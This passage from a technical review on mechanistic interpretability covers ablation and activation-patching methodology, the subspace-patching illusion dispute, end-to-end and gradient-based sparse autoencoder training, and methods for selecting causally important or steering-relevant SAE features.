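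The choice of replacement value can also change which methods look good. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some gradient-based methods for ranking a model's parts did well when the test patched in values from other inputs and much worse when it used zeros. Realistic values do not always do less harm, either. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three replacements for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and values from an alternative input lowered accuracy the most. This is expected, because such values push the model towards a specific wrong answer, whereas a mean value mostly just removes information.

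### What a claim of importance has to state

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that ablation results depend on the replacement value, the output measure and the reference distribution, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. A claim that a feature matters needs to state the replacement value, the inputs, the output measure, and whether the effect is for a single input or averaged over many.

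The choice of inputs can reverse a conclusion about whether a feature matters. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) forced attention to spread evenly over all positions. This lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on inputs like those in training but had a substantial effect on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Braun and colleagues' definition covers only the familiar inputs. Patching supports an even narrower claim, because it finds only what differs between the two inputs being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can find the parts that distinguish the leaders, but not the parts that make the answer a country.

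The output measure can hide or exaggerate an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy doesn't change unless the top answer does. They prefer the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one, but a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

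Averages also understate the importance of features that are rarely active but have a large effect when they are. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 10,000, and ablating it there raises the loss by 5 nats, enough to cut the right token's probability by a factor of about 150. Its average effect over all inputs is 0.0005 nats. A second feature whose ablation adds 0.01 nats to the loss on every input is twenty times as important on average, though it may never change the network's answer. Reporting both how often a feature is active and its average effect when active distinguishes the two cases. Some methods that decompose a network's weights instead score importance separately on every input.

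An effect also has to be compared with something. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five of a model's 144 attention heads on one part of the data and zeroed them on the rest. This had a larger effect than zeroing randomly drawn heads or heads matched by layer (p = 0.001 for both). But when the measure was how much more the heads mattered for the target task than for unrelated arithmetic, they were hard to distinguish from random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). The ablation therefore showed that these heads matter, but not that they matter for the target task in particular.

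### The dispute over subspace patching

An intervention may also produce its effect by a route that the intact network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values and then adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1:

h = (x, 0, x), and then y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

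The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ is called causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is called dormant because it would affect the output but is zero on every input.

We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two, w = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. That is the network's normal output for an input of 5, as if the patch had found where the network stores x. The disconnected part of w supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant part carries it to the output. Patching along either part alone would leave the output unchanged.

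Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, attention heads in the middle layers send later heads a signal for which of the two names came first. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal in the residual stream and in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that, when patched, best produces a desired change in output, and patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a 100% drop in logit difference would mean that the two names have equal logits.

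| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the next matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the MLP's activation along one direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right answer, even though replacing the entire activation slightly favoured that answer. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the component of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, although patching that component alone had no effect. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. MLPs provide many opportunities for this, since the output matrix here maps at least 2,304 of its 3,072 input dimensions to zero.

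In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights don't read, so a good direction for a feature may include some of that variation. To show this, they applied the test from the third row of the table to h₃, the direction that plainly carries the signal in the toy network. The part of h₃ that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone changed the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion by this test.

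This figure depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap, but rescaling closes it. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too. Because the toy network has only one output, hidden activations affect it only through their component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of each candidate that affects the output lies along that direction. The test therefore can't separate the two candidates in this network, which supports the broader complaint that it isn't a reliable definition of an illusion. Makelov and colleagues call the toy distinction artificial themselves, because rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, they say, such a rotation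 would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

On GPT-2 the two groups agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and flipped about 4% of answers through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream. They treat the 4% as a null result, and warn that a large percentage drop in logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but nothing else changes. But the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, so a drop of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues reply to such objections that several parts of a model often share a signal, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer.

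It is harder to tell what the patch shows about how the network normally works. Replacing the whole MLP activation did not push the answer towards the other name, so the layer's net contribution does not carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel, and that the patch disturbs only one of them. Replacing the whole activation would give the same result in either case. They find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

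Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, extend the concern beyond learned directions. They found that three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, move activations away from those the network produces naturally. They also built a small ReLU network in which adding the average difference between class A and class B makes the network classify B inputs as A. In one of the two cases, the change depends entirely on a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. It also follows from the network's weights that the mean of its two class A activations produces a score of zero, so the network does not assign that mean to class A. Mean ablation can therefore also put a network in an unnatural state.

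Grant and colleagues allow that some unnatural activations do not spoil an experiment. If the departure lies in directions that later layers ignore, it does not undermine a claim about the output, though it may undermine a claim about the steps in between. They reduced the departures by adding to distributed alignment search a penalty that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same feature values. On artificial data, training on this penalty alone cut the distance between the distributions of patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. A hidden pathway may still be active when the distance is smaller, and testing in one context may not reveal it. In an extended version of their ReLU network, the same patch produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, although those contexts would never produce C without the patch.

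## Can features be learned by how much they affect the output?

Braun and colleagues replaced the reconstruction error in SAE training with a measure of the change in the model's output, which they call end-to-end training. For small errors, this measure is close to the ½dᵀHd derived earlier, so an error is weighted by its effect on the output rather than its length.

### Three losses

The experiments compare three kinds of SAE with the same architecture and sparsity penalty. Let a be the activation at layer l and â its reconstruction. Let y be the model's original output probabilities and ŷ its output probabilities when â replaces a. The local SAE is the standard kind, trained with the loss ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁.

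The output-only SAE ignores the distance between a and â. Training inserts â, runs the remaining layers of the frozen model, and compares the two predictions:

output-only loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

The downstream SAE also pays a penalty for changing the activations at later layers:

downstream loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + (β / (L − l)) · Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

L is the number of layers, the sum runs over the layers k after l, and âₖ is the activation at layer k when the model continues from â. Even this loss doesn't compare â with a at layer l. The output-only and downstream SAEs both count as end-to-end and are slow to train, because every training step runs the later layers forwards and then backwards to compute gradients.

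### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained the SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layers 2, 6 and 10. They used 400,000 samples of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of about 410 million tokens. They varied φ to get SAEs of different sparsity. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. A feature is live if it switches on at least once in 500,000 tokens.

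| | Local | Output-only | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per position | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live features | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Training time | 4h 45m | 11h 20m | 11h 24m |

The local SAE needed two and a half times as many active features as the output-only SAE to keep the increase in loss equally small. With about 40 features active in each, the local SAE raised the loss by 0.228, the output-only SAE by 0.099 and the downstream SAE by 0.124. Across SAEs with 50 to 300 active features, both end-to-end kinds caused less than 45% of the local SAE's loss increase.

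End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, depending on the layer, but the extra computing time does not seem to explain its better results. When Braun and colleagues enlarged the local SAE's dictionary by two thirds or, separately, doubled its training data, its trade-off between sparsity and loss did not noticeably improve.

The difference in live features is weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduced the number of live features in any of the three kinds of SAE, with little harm up to a point. Runs with larger gradients also tended to end with fewer live features, and the downstream SAE in the table had gradients about 27 times as large as the local one's. Some of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 may therefore come from training settings rather than from the choice of loss.

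They also measured how interpretable the features were. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a description of each feature from five text samples that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the description to predict the feature's activity on other samples. More accurate predictions gave the feature a higher interpretability score. On about 200 features per dictionary, downstream and local SAEs of similar sparsity scored about the same. Among SAEs with similar loss increases, the downstream ones scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. They did not include the output-only SAE in these comparisons.

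### The same output by a different route

The main weakness of training on the output alone is that different activations can produce the same output. Suppose a network's activation is (h₁, h₂), and its next layer computes u = h₁ and n = ReLU(h₂ − h₁). The output is u + n. On real inputs the activation is always (x, 0) with x ≥ 0, so n is zero and the output is x.

An SAE with a single feature could write x into the first position, which reproduces the activation exactly. It could also write x into the second position, in which case u is zero, n is x, and the output is still x. Both SAEs match the output and have the same sparsity penalty, so the output-only loss doesn't distinguish them, and which one training finds depends on the seed. But the second SAE works only through a neuron that is never active in the intact network, much like the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.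 The downstream loss is lower for the first SAE, because it gives the next layer the values (x, 0), as in the original network, while the second gives (0, x).

Braun and colleagues found evidence of both problems in GPT-2 small. With the output-only SAE inserted, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with the local SAE, even though the two SAEs worsened the model's predictions equally. Output-only SAEs trained from two different seeds also learned quite different features. Their sparsity and loss increase hardly depended on the seed, so the difference in features could not have been detected from those two scores.

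Part of the change of route comes from the length of the vectors. Excluding the first position in each text, the output-only reconstructions at layer 6 were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE and 56% for the downstream SAE. Each block rescales the activation before using it, so a shrunken vector can still produce nearly the right output. But each block also adds its own output to that vector, and shrinking the vector changes the mixture that later layers receive. An added vector of length 10 is a tenth as long as an activation of length 100, but about a third as long as one of length 31. Shrinkage is only part of the explanation, because the output-only SAE still reproduced later activations worse than the other SAEs after Braun and colleagues corrected for length.

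The downstream loss largely fixed both problems. Errors in the later layers were almost the same as the local SAE's, and two seeds produced similar features, as they did for local SAEs. However, Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may encourage the SAE to learn features that matter less to the output. The residual stream also carries directions that no block reads, so an SAE that leaves one out at layer 6 is penalised for it at layers 7, 8 and onwards. The downstream SAE is therefore a compromise between explaining the output and reproducing the network's activations.

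### A direction that the downstream SAE drops

The new loss can leave out features, as an example in the appendix shows. Braun and colleagues mapped the layer 10 features from the local and downstream dictionaries in two dimensions, placing similar features close together. One region held 593 local features and only 2 downstream ones. The features in it had no common theme, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

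This direction is almost the same as that of the enormous activations GPT-2 produces at the first position of every text. The downstream SAE reproduced it nearly perfectly there, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction, but at all other positions the correlation was 0.262, far lower than the local SAE's.

To test whether the omission mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the direction with the component from another text, at positions after the first. The output changed by a KL divergence of 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. This is a case of the earlier (u, v) example in a real model. The local SAE had used hundreds of features partly to describe that direction.

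This case explains only a little of the downstream SAE's advantage, though, because the cluster made up about 2% of the local SAE's about 33,000 live features at this layer. The penalty on later activations was also weak here, because Braun and colleagues set β to 0.05 at layer 10, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6, and few layers remained to be matched. The direction may therefore have been easier to drop than it would have been earlier in the network.

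### Is the method only improving its own yardstick?

Before end-to-end training was introduced, researchers already judged SAEs by how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. End-to-end training optimises nearly the same quantity, so it is open to the objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Braun and colleagues raise this objection and reply that mechanistic interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and that optimising for performance explained is therefore optimising for the goal.

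The reply works if the goal is a short description from which the model's outputs can be recovered, but it doesn't show that the network uses these features. The output-only SAE has an excellent score even though the later layers compute the output differently, and Braun and colleagues added the downstream terms because the score couldn't rule this out. Evidence that the network uses the features has to come from measurements that the SAE wasn't trained to optimize.

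Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 small's layer 6 activations along individual feature directions and measured how much the predictions changed. They chose live features that were not active in the given text. Among SAEs with about 30 active features, the output-only features had the smallest effect of the three kinds, although their effect should be large if end-to-end training finds the features the model depends on most. Local features had more effect than downstream ones for small pushes, but the gap narrowed for larger ones.

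Lee and Heimersheim suspect that output-only features point more evenly in all directions, and so would resemble the evenly spread random directions that GPT-2 is less sensitive to. They also warn that matching the SAEs by number of active features may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE explains more of the model's performance with the same number. Pushing a feature into a text where it doesn't belong is a steering test, which is weak evidence of what the model relies on. The result is evidence against a simple reading of "functionally important", but it doesn't show that the local features are better.

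A second problem is that the score can improve without any change to the features. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the SAE and trained small corrections to the language model around it, to bring the model's predictions with the SAE inserted closer to its original ones. On SAEs for Gemma 2 models, this removed 30% to 55% of the loss increase caused by inserting the SAE, after only 15 million tokens of training. A large part of the usual score therefore depends on how well the later layers work with a given reconstruction. Chen and colleagues showed this by changing the language model, which end-to-end training leaves fixed.

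The choice of output measure also matters. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE that lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.20 when inserted, so the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activation. The usual score would rate this SAE above a perfect reconstruction. The paper then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on squared error plus KL divergence. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 (values so large that they are presumably sums over many tokens), while the cross-entropy loss rose to 0.07 above the original model's, so the SAE reproduced the model's output more closely even though it made text prediction worse. Braun and colleagues train on KL divergence, which avoids confusing better text prediction with closer agreement with the model, although they report their main comparison in cross-entropy.

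### Selecting active features by gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept squared error as the loss and changed which features the SAE may use. Where a TopK SAE goes by the feature values zᵢ alone, their gradient SAE keeps the k features with the largest

zᵢ · (1 + γ·|Dᵢ·g|)

where Dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and g is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The product zᵢ·|Dᵢ·g| is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the feature were set to zero. Olmo and colleagues set γ to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but |Dᵢ·g| was typically only 0.00002 to 0.00003. A feature with a value of 1 and a |Dᵢ·g| of 0.00004 then scores 5, and beats a feature with a value of 3 and no effect on the loss. Since the SAE must rebuild the activation from the features that survive this selection,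 training turns its dictionary towards directions that affect predictions.

On GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE and raised the loss slightly less. With 32 features active, 34% of its features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The largest gain was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each feature's direction to the activation and measured how much this changed the probability of the tokens the direction favours when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The average increase was more than five times as large as for TopK features, and other tokens gained less. The strongest features in both dictionaries were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its features did nothing.

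Three people also judged 384 features without knowing which SAE each came from. They found the gradient and TopK features about equally easy to interpret and the end-to-end ones slightly harder. Braun and colleagues had found no such disadvantage using automated scores, but they scored only the downstream version.

A drawback of gradient SAEs is that they need a pass through the later layers and back, as well as the activation, to determine which features are active. The prediction loss also depends on the token that actually comes next, so a feature may switch on partly because of a token the model hasn't read yet. This makes it odd to treat the feature's activity as part of the model's own computation. Olmo and colleagues add that a gradient may be uninformative on the plateaus around real activations. A gradient would also miss a feature like the x in the earlier min(x, 1) example.

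### A short fine-tuning at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked how much of the benefit requires end-to-end training from the start. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

fine-tuning loss = ½ · (‖a − â‖² + α·KL)

In each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so the two terms contribute equally. Their total stays the same size as the squared error alone, so the sparsity penalty keeps its relative strength. α is hard to set by hand because it ranged from 50 to 1,000 across models, layers and ways of scaling the activations. Unlike the downstream loss, this loss compares activations at the SAE's own layer.

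The fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen compared it with training SAEs on both terms throughout, using 500 million tokens for each method. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, the short fine-tuning did as well or better in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and was still improving when training ended. The savings can be much larger in practice, because end-to-end training rules out common shortcuts such as running the language model only up to the layer being studied or reusing one set of activations for several SAEs.

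Leaving the squared error out of fine-tuning barely changed the output loss but made the reconstructions much worse. Including it gives the SAE less freedom to depart from the original activations, as Braun and colleagues' output-only SAEs did.

Karvonen also fine-tuned SAEs with a rank-2 adapter, which can shift every feature's direction, but only within one plane that all the features share. Even this small correction captured more than half of the full improvement. Adding a small trainable layer after the SAE captured about 60%, and adding one to a fine-tuned SAE helped very little, so these methods seem to correct the same error. Karvonen concludes that training on squared error finds meaningful features but leaves a simple mistake that several methods can fix. If so, much of the gap between local and end-to-end SAEs comes from a distortion that all the features share, and only the rest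 from learning the wrong features. Braun and colleagues had inferred from the gap that local SAEs learn features that aren't the most important ones.

Karvonen tested the fine-tuned features on SAEBench and found them better at some tasks and worse at others. In ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning improved scores on tests of whether single features match known concepts and whether changing a feature can alter one fact about a city without altering others. It made features worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and partly reversed, as features got better at removing the correlation and worse at altering single facts.

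SAEs trained with both terms from the start did noticeably worse than the others on several of these tests, despite nearly equal loss. Karvonen offers two explanations. The first is that end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, so each batch contains related tokens that ordinary training would shuffle apart. He found only minor differences when he fine-tuned with batches sixteen times as large, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but he didn't repeat the check for full end-to-end training. The second is that these SAEs may be more faithful to the model's computation, and that the computation is more tangled than the tests assume. SAEBench scores can't be used to tell whether these SAEs are worse or are more faithful but harder to interpret.

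### Larger models

The gain in loss carries over to models larger than GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, some on squared error (standard) and some on KL divergence alone (output-only). On Gemma, the output-only SAE reached a loss of 2.60 in 37 hours, while the standard one took 59. The output-only SAE got to 2.57 after 243 hours, but the standard one never reached 2.59. By this measure, output-only training made better use of computing time, even though each step takes more computation. Chen and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the language model, reached 2.57 on Gemma in 12 hours, but on Llama the output-only SAE eventually reached the lowest loss.

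The evidence on interpretability is less favourable to KL training. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained standard and KL-trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with dictionaries of 32,768 features and up to 144 million tokens. They measured interpretability by how well a written description of a feature predicts its activity, and coverage by whether some single feature could separate, say, married users from divorced ones. As training data increased, the interpretability of the KL-trained SAEs levelled off and their coverage fell. Raising the number of active features from 16 to 50 improved standard SAEs substantially, but improved KL-trained ones less.

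Huang and colleagues suggest that KL divergence captures the relevant information with fewer features but may be too easy to minimise, leaving little signal to learn from. The short texts may also have contributed, because KL was measured over segments of 16 tokens, and a feature for marital status lowers it only if marital status changes the predictions within that segment. Defenders of reconstruction would expect this drawback of dropping unused information. However, Huang and colleagues' training runs were short, using about a third of the data that Braun and colleagues used for a far smaller model.

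*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) tests more directly whether the active features matter. It inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the network, sets the features with the largest values to zero, and measures how much further the output moves from the original. End-to-end training doesn't zero features, so it doesn't optimise this quantity. The test is therefore less open than the loss figures to the objection that SAEs are being scored on what they were trained to optimise. But an SAE can score higher by packing more information into each of its largest features.

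A large average effect doesn't show whether a particular feature is necessary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated features tied to a single token, using three families of SAE on six language models. Removing the feature lowered the token's logit in all six models. But for the same token and model, the feature could be necessary in one SAE family's dictionary and locally redundant in another's. The paper recommends repeating ablation tests when switching SAE families, and notes that SAEBench doesn't directly measure whether individual features are necessary.

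## How can the features that matter be picked out of an existing dictionary?

End-to-end training is slow, and public collections of standard SAEs already exist, so researchers often work with a dictionary that someone else trained on squared error. They can't change its features, so they select the ones that affect a particular output. The direct way is to ablate each feature and rerun the model, which takes one run per active feature on every input. With an SAE at every layer and thousands of inputs, this takes too much compute, so most selection methods start from a faster estimate of each feature's effect.

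### Estimating the effect of removal

On a given input, feature i adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction, where fᵢ is its value and dᵢ its decoder direction. Removing the feature therefore changes the activation by −fᵢdᵢ. Let m be the output measure, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, and g the gradient of m with respect to the activation. Then

change in m ≈ −fᵢ · (dᵢ·g)

The product dᵢ·g is the slope, or how fast m rises with the feature's value. Suppose one feature has a value of 4 and a slope of 0.5, and another has a value of 10 and a slope of 0.01. Removing the first lowers m by about 2, while removing the second lowers it by only about 0.1, even though the second is more active. Olmo and colleagues built the same product into their gradient SAE, but here it is used to rank features after training.

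For a pair of inputs, attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing fᵢ, the feature's value on the first input, with f′ᵢ, its value on the second, as (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) · (dᵢ·g). Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every feature in the network.

The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the feature's actual value and its replacement. For the earlier unit min(x, 1) at x = 3, the estimate is zero, although removing x lowers the output by 1. For max(x, 2) at x = 3, the slope is 1 and the estimated fall is 3, but the output falls only from 3 to 2. The estimate also doesn't work if m is the KL divergence from the original output, because the slope of that divergence is zero at the original activation and every feature would score zero.

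Integrated gradients reduce the first problem by averaging the slope at several points between the replacement value and the actual value. For min(x, 1), the slope is 1 while x is below 1 and zero from there to 3, so its average is one third. Multiplying by the change of 3 gives a fall of 1, which is correct. Ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7 give an estimate of 1.2, because the slope is 1 at four of them. More points require more computation, and features in different layers need separate passes if one depends on another.

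Even an exact measure of a feature's importance can mislead. Removing a feature may have no effect because another replaces it, and a few very large activations can distort the whole ranking.

### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt to find the SAE features behind a behaviour by directly patching one layer of Pythia-410M on the indirect object task. Patching a few features changed the output more effectively than patching principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

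Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used gradient estimates to extend the search to a whole network. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, and treated the error as one more part of the network. Features and errors together reproduce the model exactly, so any effect that doesn't come from the features appears in the errors.

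Marks and colleagues mainly tested their method on subject–verb agreement. A typical pair of inputs was "The teacher" and "The teachers", and they measured the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They estimated the effect of every feature and error with ten-step integrated gradients, and kept those above a threshold, together with the links between them, as a "sparse feature circuit". They also checked the one-step estimate, which takes less compute. It was accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it was too low. These parts have the most layers after them, so their effects have more chances to become nonlinear.

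To score a circuit C, they replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing just a few of the selected features eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with all the SAE errors left in place. These scores cover layer 2 onwards, because earlier parts mostly respond to specific words, which may not recur in the test sentences.

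The errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations, but the model depends on them heavily. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors from their circuits, performance stayed far below the full model's, however many features they kept. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Each error is a whole vector but counts as one part, so comparing 100 parts with 1,500 neurons overstates the SAE circuits' advantage, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Errors accounted for a smaller proportion of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and Marks and colleagues suggest that this proportion could serve as a measure of SAE quality.

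Circuits small enough for a person to inspect can also leave out most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues examined by hand a circuit of 86 features and errors for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). Its features included detectors for the subject's number and for the start of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance came from parts it omits.

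A second experiment tested whether people can use such a selection. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each feature and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on biographies balanced by gender. A gender accuracy of 50 means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

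| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed after reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Selecting features by human judgement worked as well as selecting them with labels that the judges never saw, and better for the worst group. This result comes from one task on a very small model, but it shows why a list of important features can be useful even when most of them are undesirable. Removing the 55 features changed the original classifier's behaviour so much because it relied heavily on them.

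### What activates a feature and what it changes

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared what activates a feature with its effect on the output. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and took the 20 tokens with the highest resulting values. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20.

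For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral text "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the value of the most active feature. They then took the favoured token that now ranked highest and computed

(1 − r/V) · p

where r is its rank, V the size of the vocabulary and p its probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity. It is close to 1 if the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of its favoured tokens.

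Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Raising its activation had little effect until the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that makes forms of "hair" more likely had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising its activation moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

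The next experiment tested whether output scores predict how well steering works. Without any selection, a steered continuation of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's favoured tokens on average. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Depth explains part of the improvement, but even among features from later layers the average rose from about 0.8 to the same range. Some improvement was nearly guaranteed, because the test counts the same 20 favoured tokens as the output score.

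AxBench, a benchmark for steering, provides a more independent test. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546, on a scale from 0 to 2. At layer 31 it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but that is relative to lower SAE scores published with AxBench. Relative to their own unfiltered features, the gains are 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the average for other methods includes them. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

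### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels on each of three language models. They measured interpretability with an automated test of written descriptions, like the one Braun and colleagues used, and steering with AxBench's method.

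The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). This is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features, and indistinguishable from zero among those with 160 or more.

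Wang and colleagues suspected that features with no effect on the output were obscuring the relationship, so they proposed selecting features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the log probability of the model's top token changes. A large change in either direction makes the feature a candidate for steering. Unlike the output score, this method doesn't require the feature to promote any particular token.

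| AxBench steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper describes this as a 52.52% improvement over selection by output score, but that figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over no selection. The relative gains over selection by output score, calculated from the scores in the table, are 41%, 37% and 13%. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of high-ranking features for each SAE and kept the best, which would raise the score somewhat even if the groups differed only by chance.

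After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict performance among the features that steer best. The result is consistent with that conclusion. But each SAE contributed only 100 features before selection, and averages over the few selected are noisier, which also weakens correlations. Both correlations are across dictionaries, so they don't show whether more interpretable features steer better within a single dictionary.

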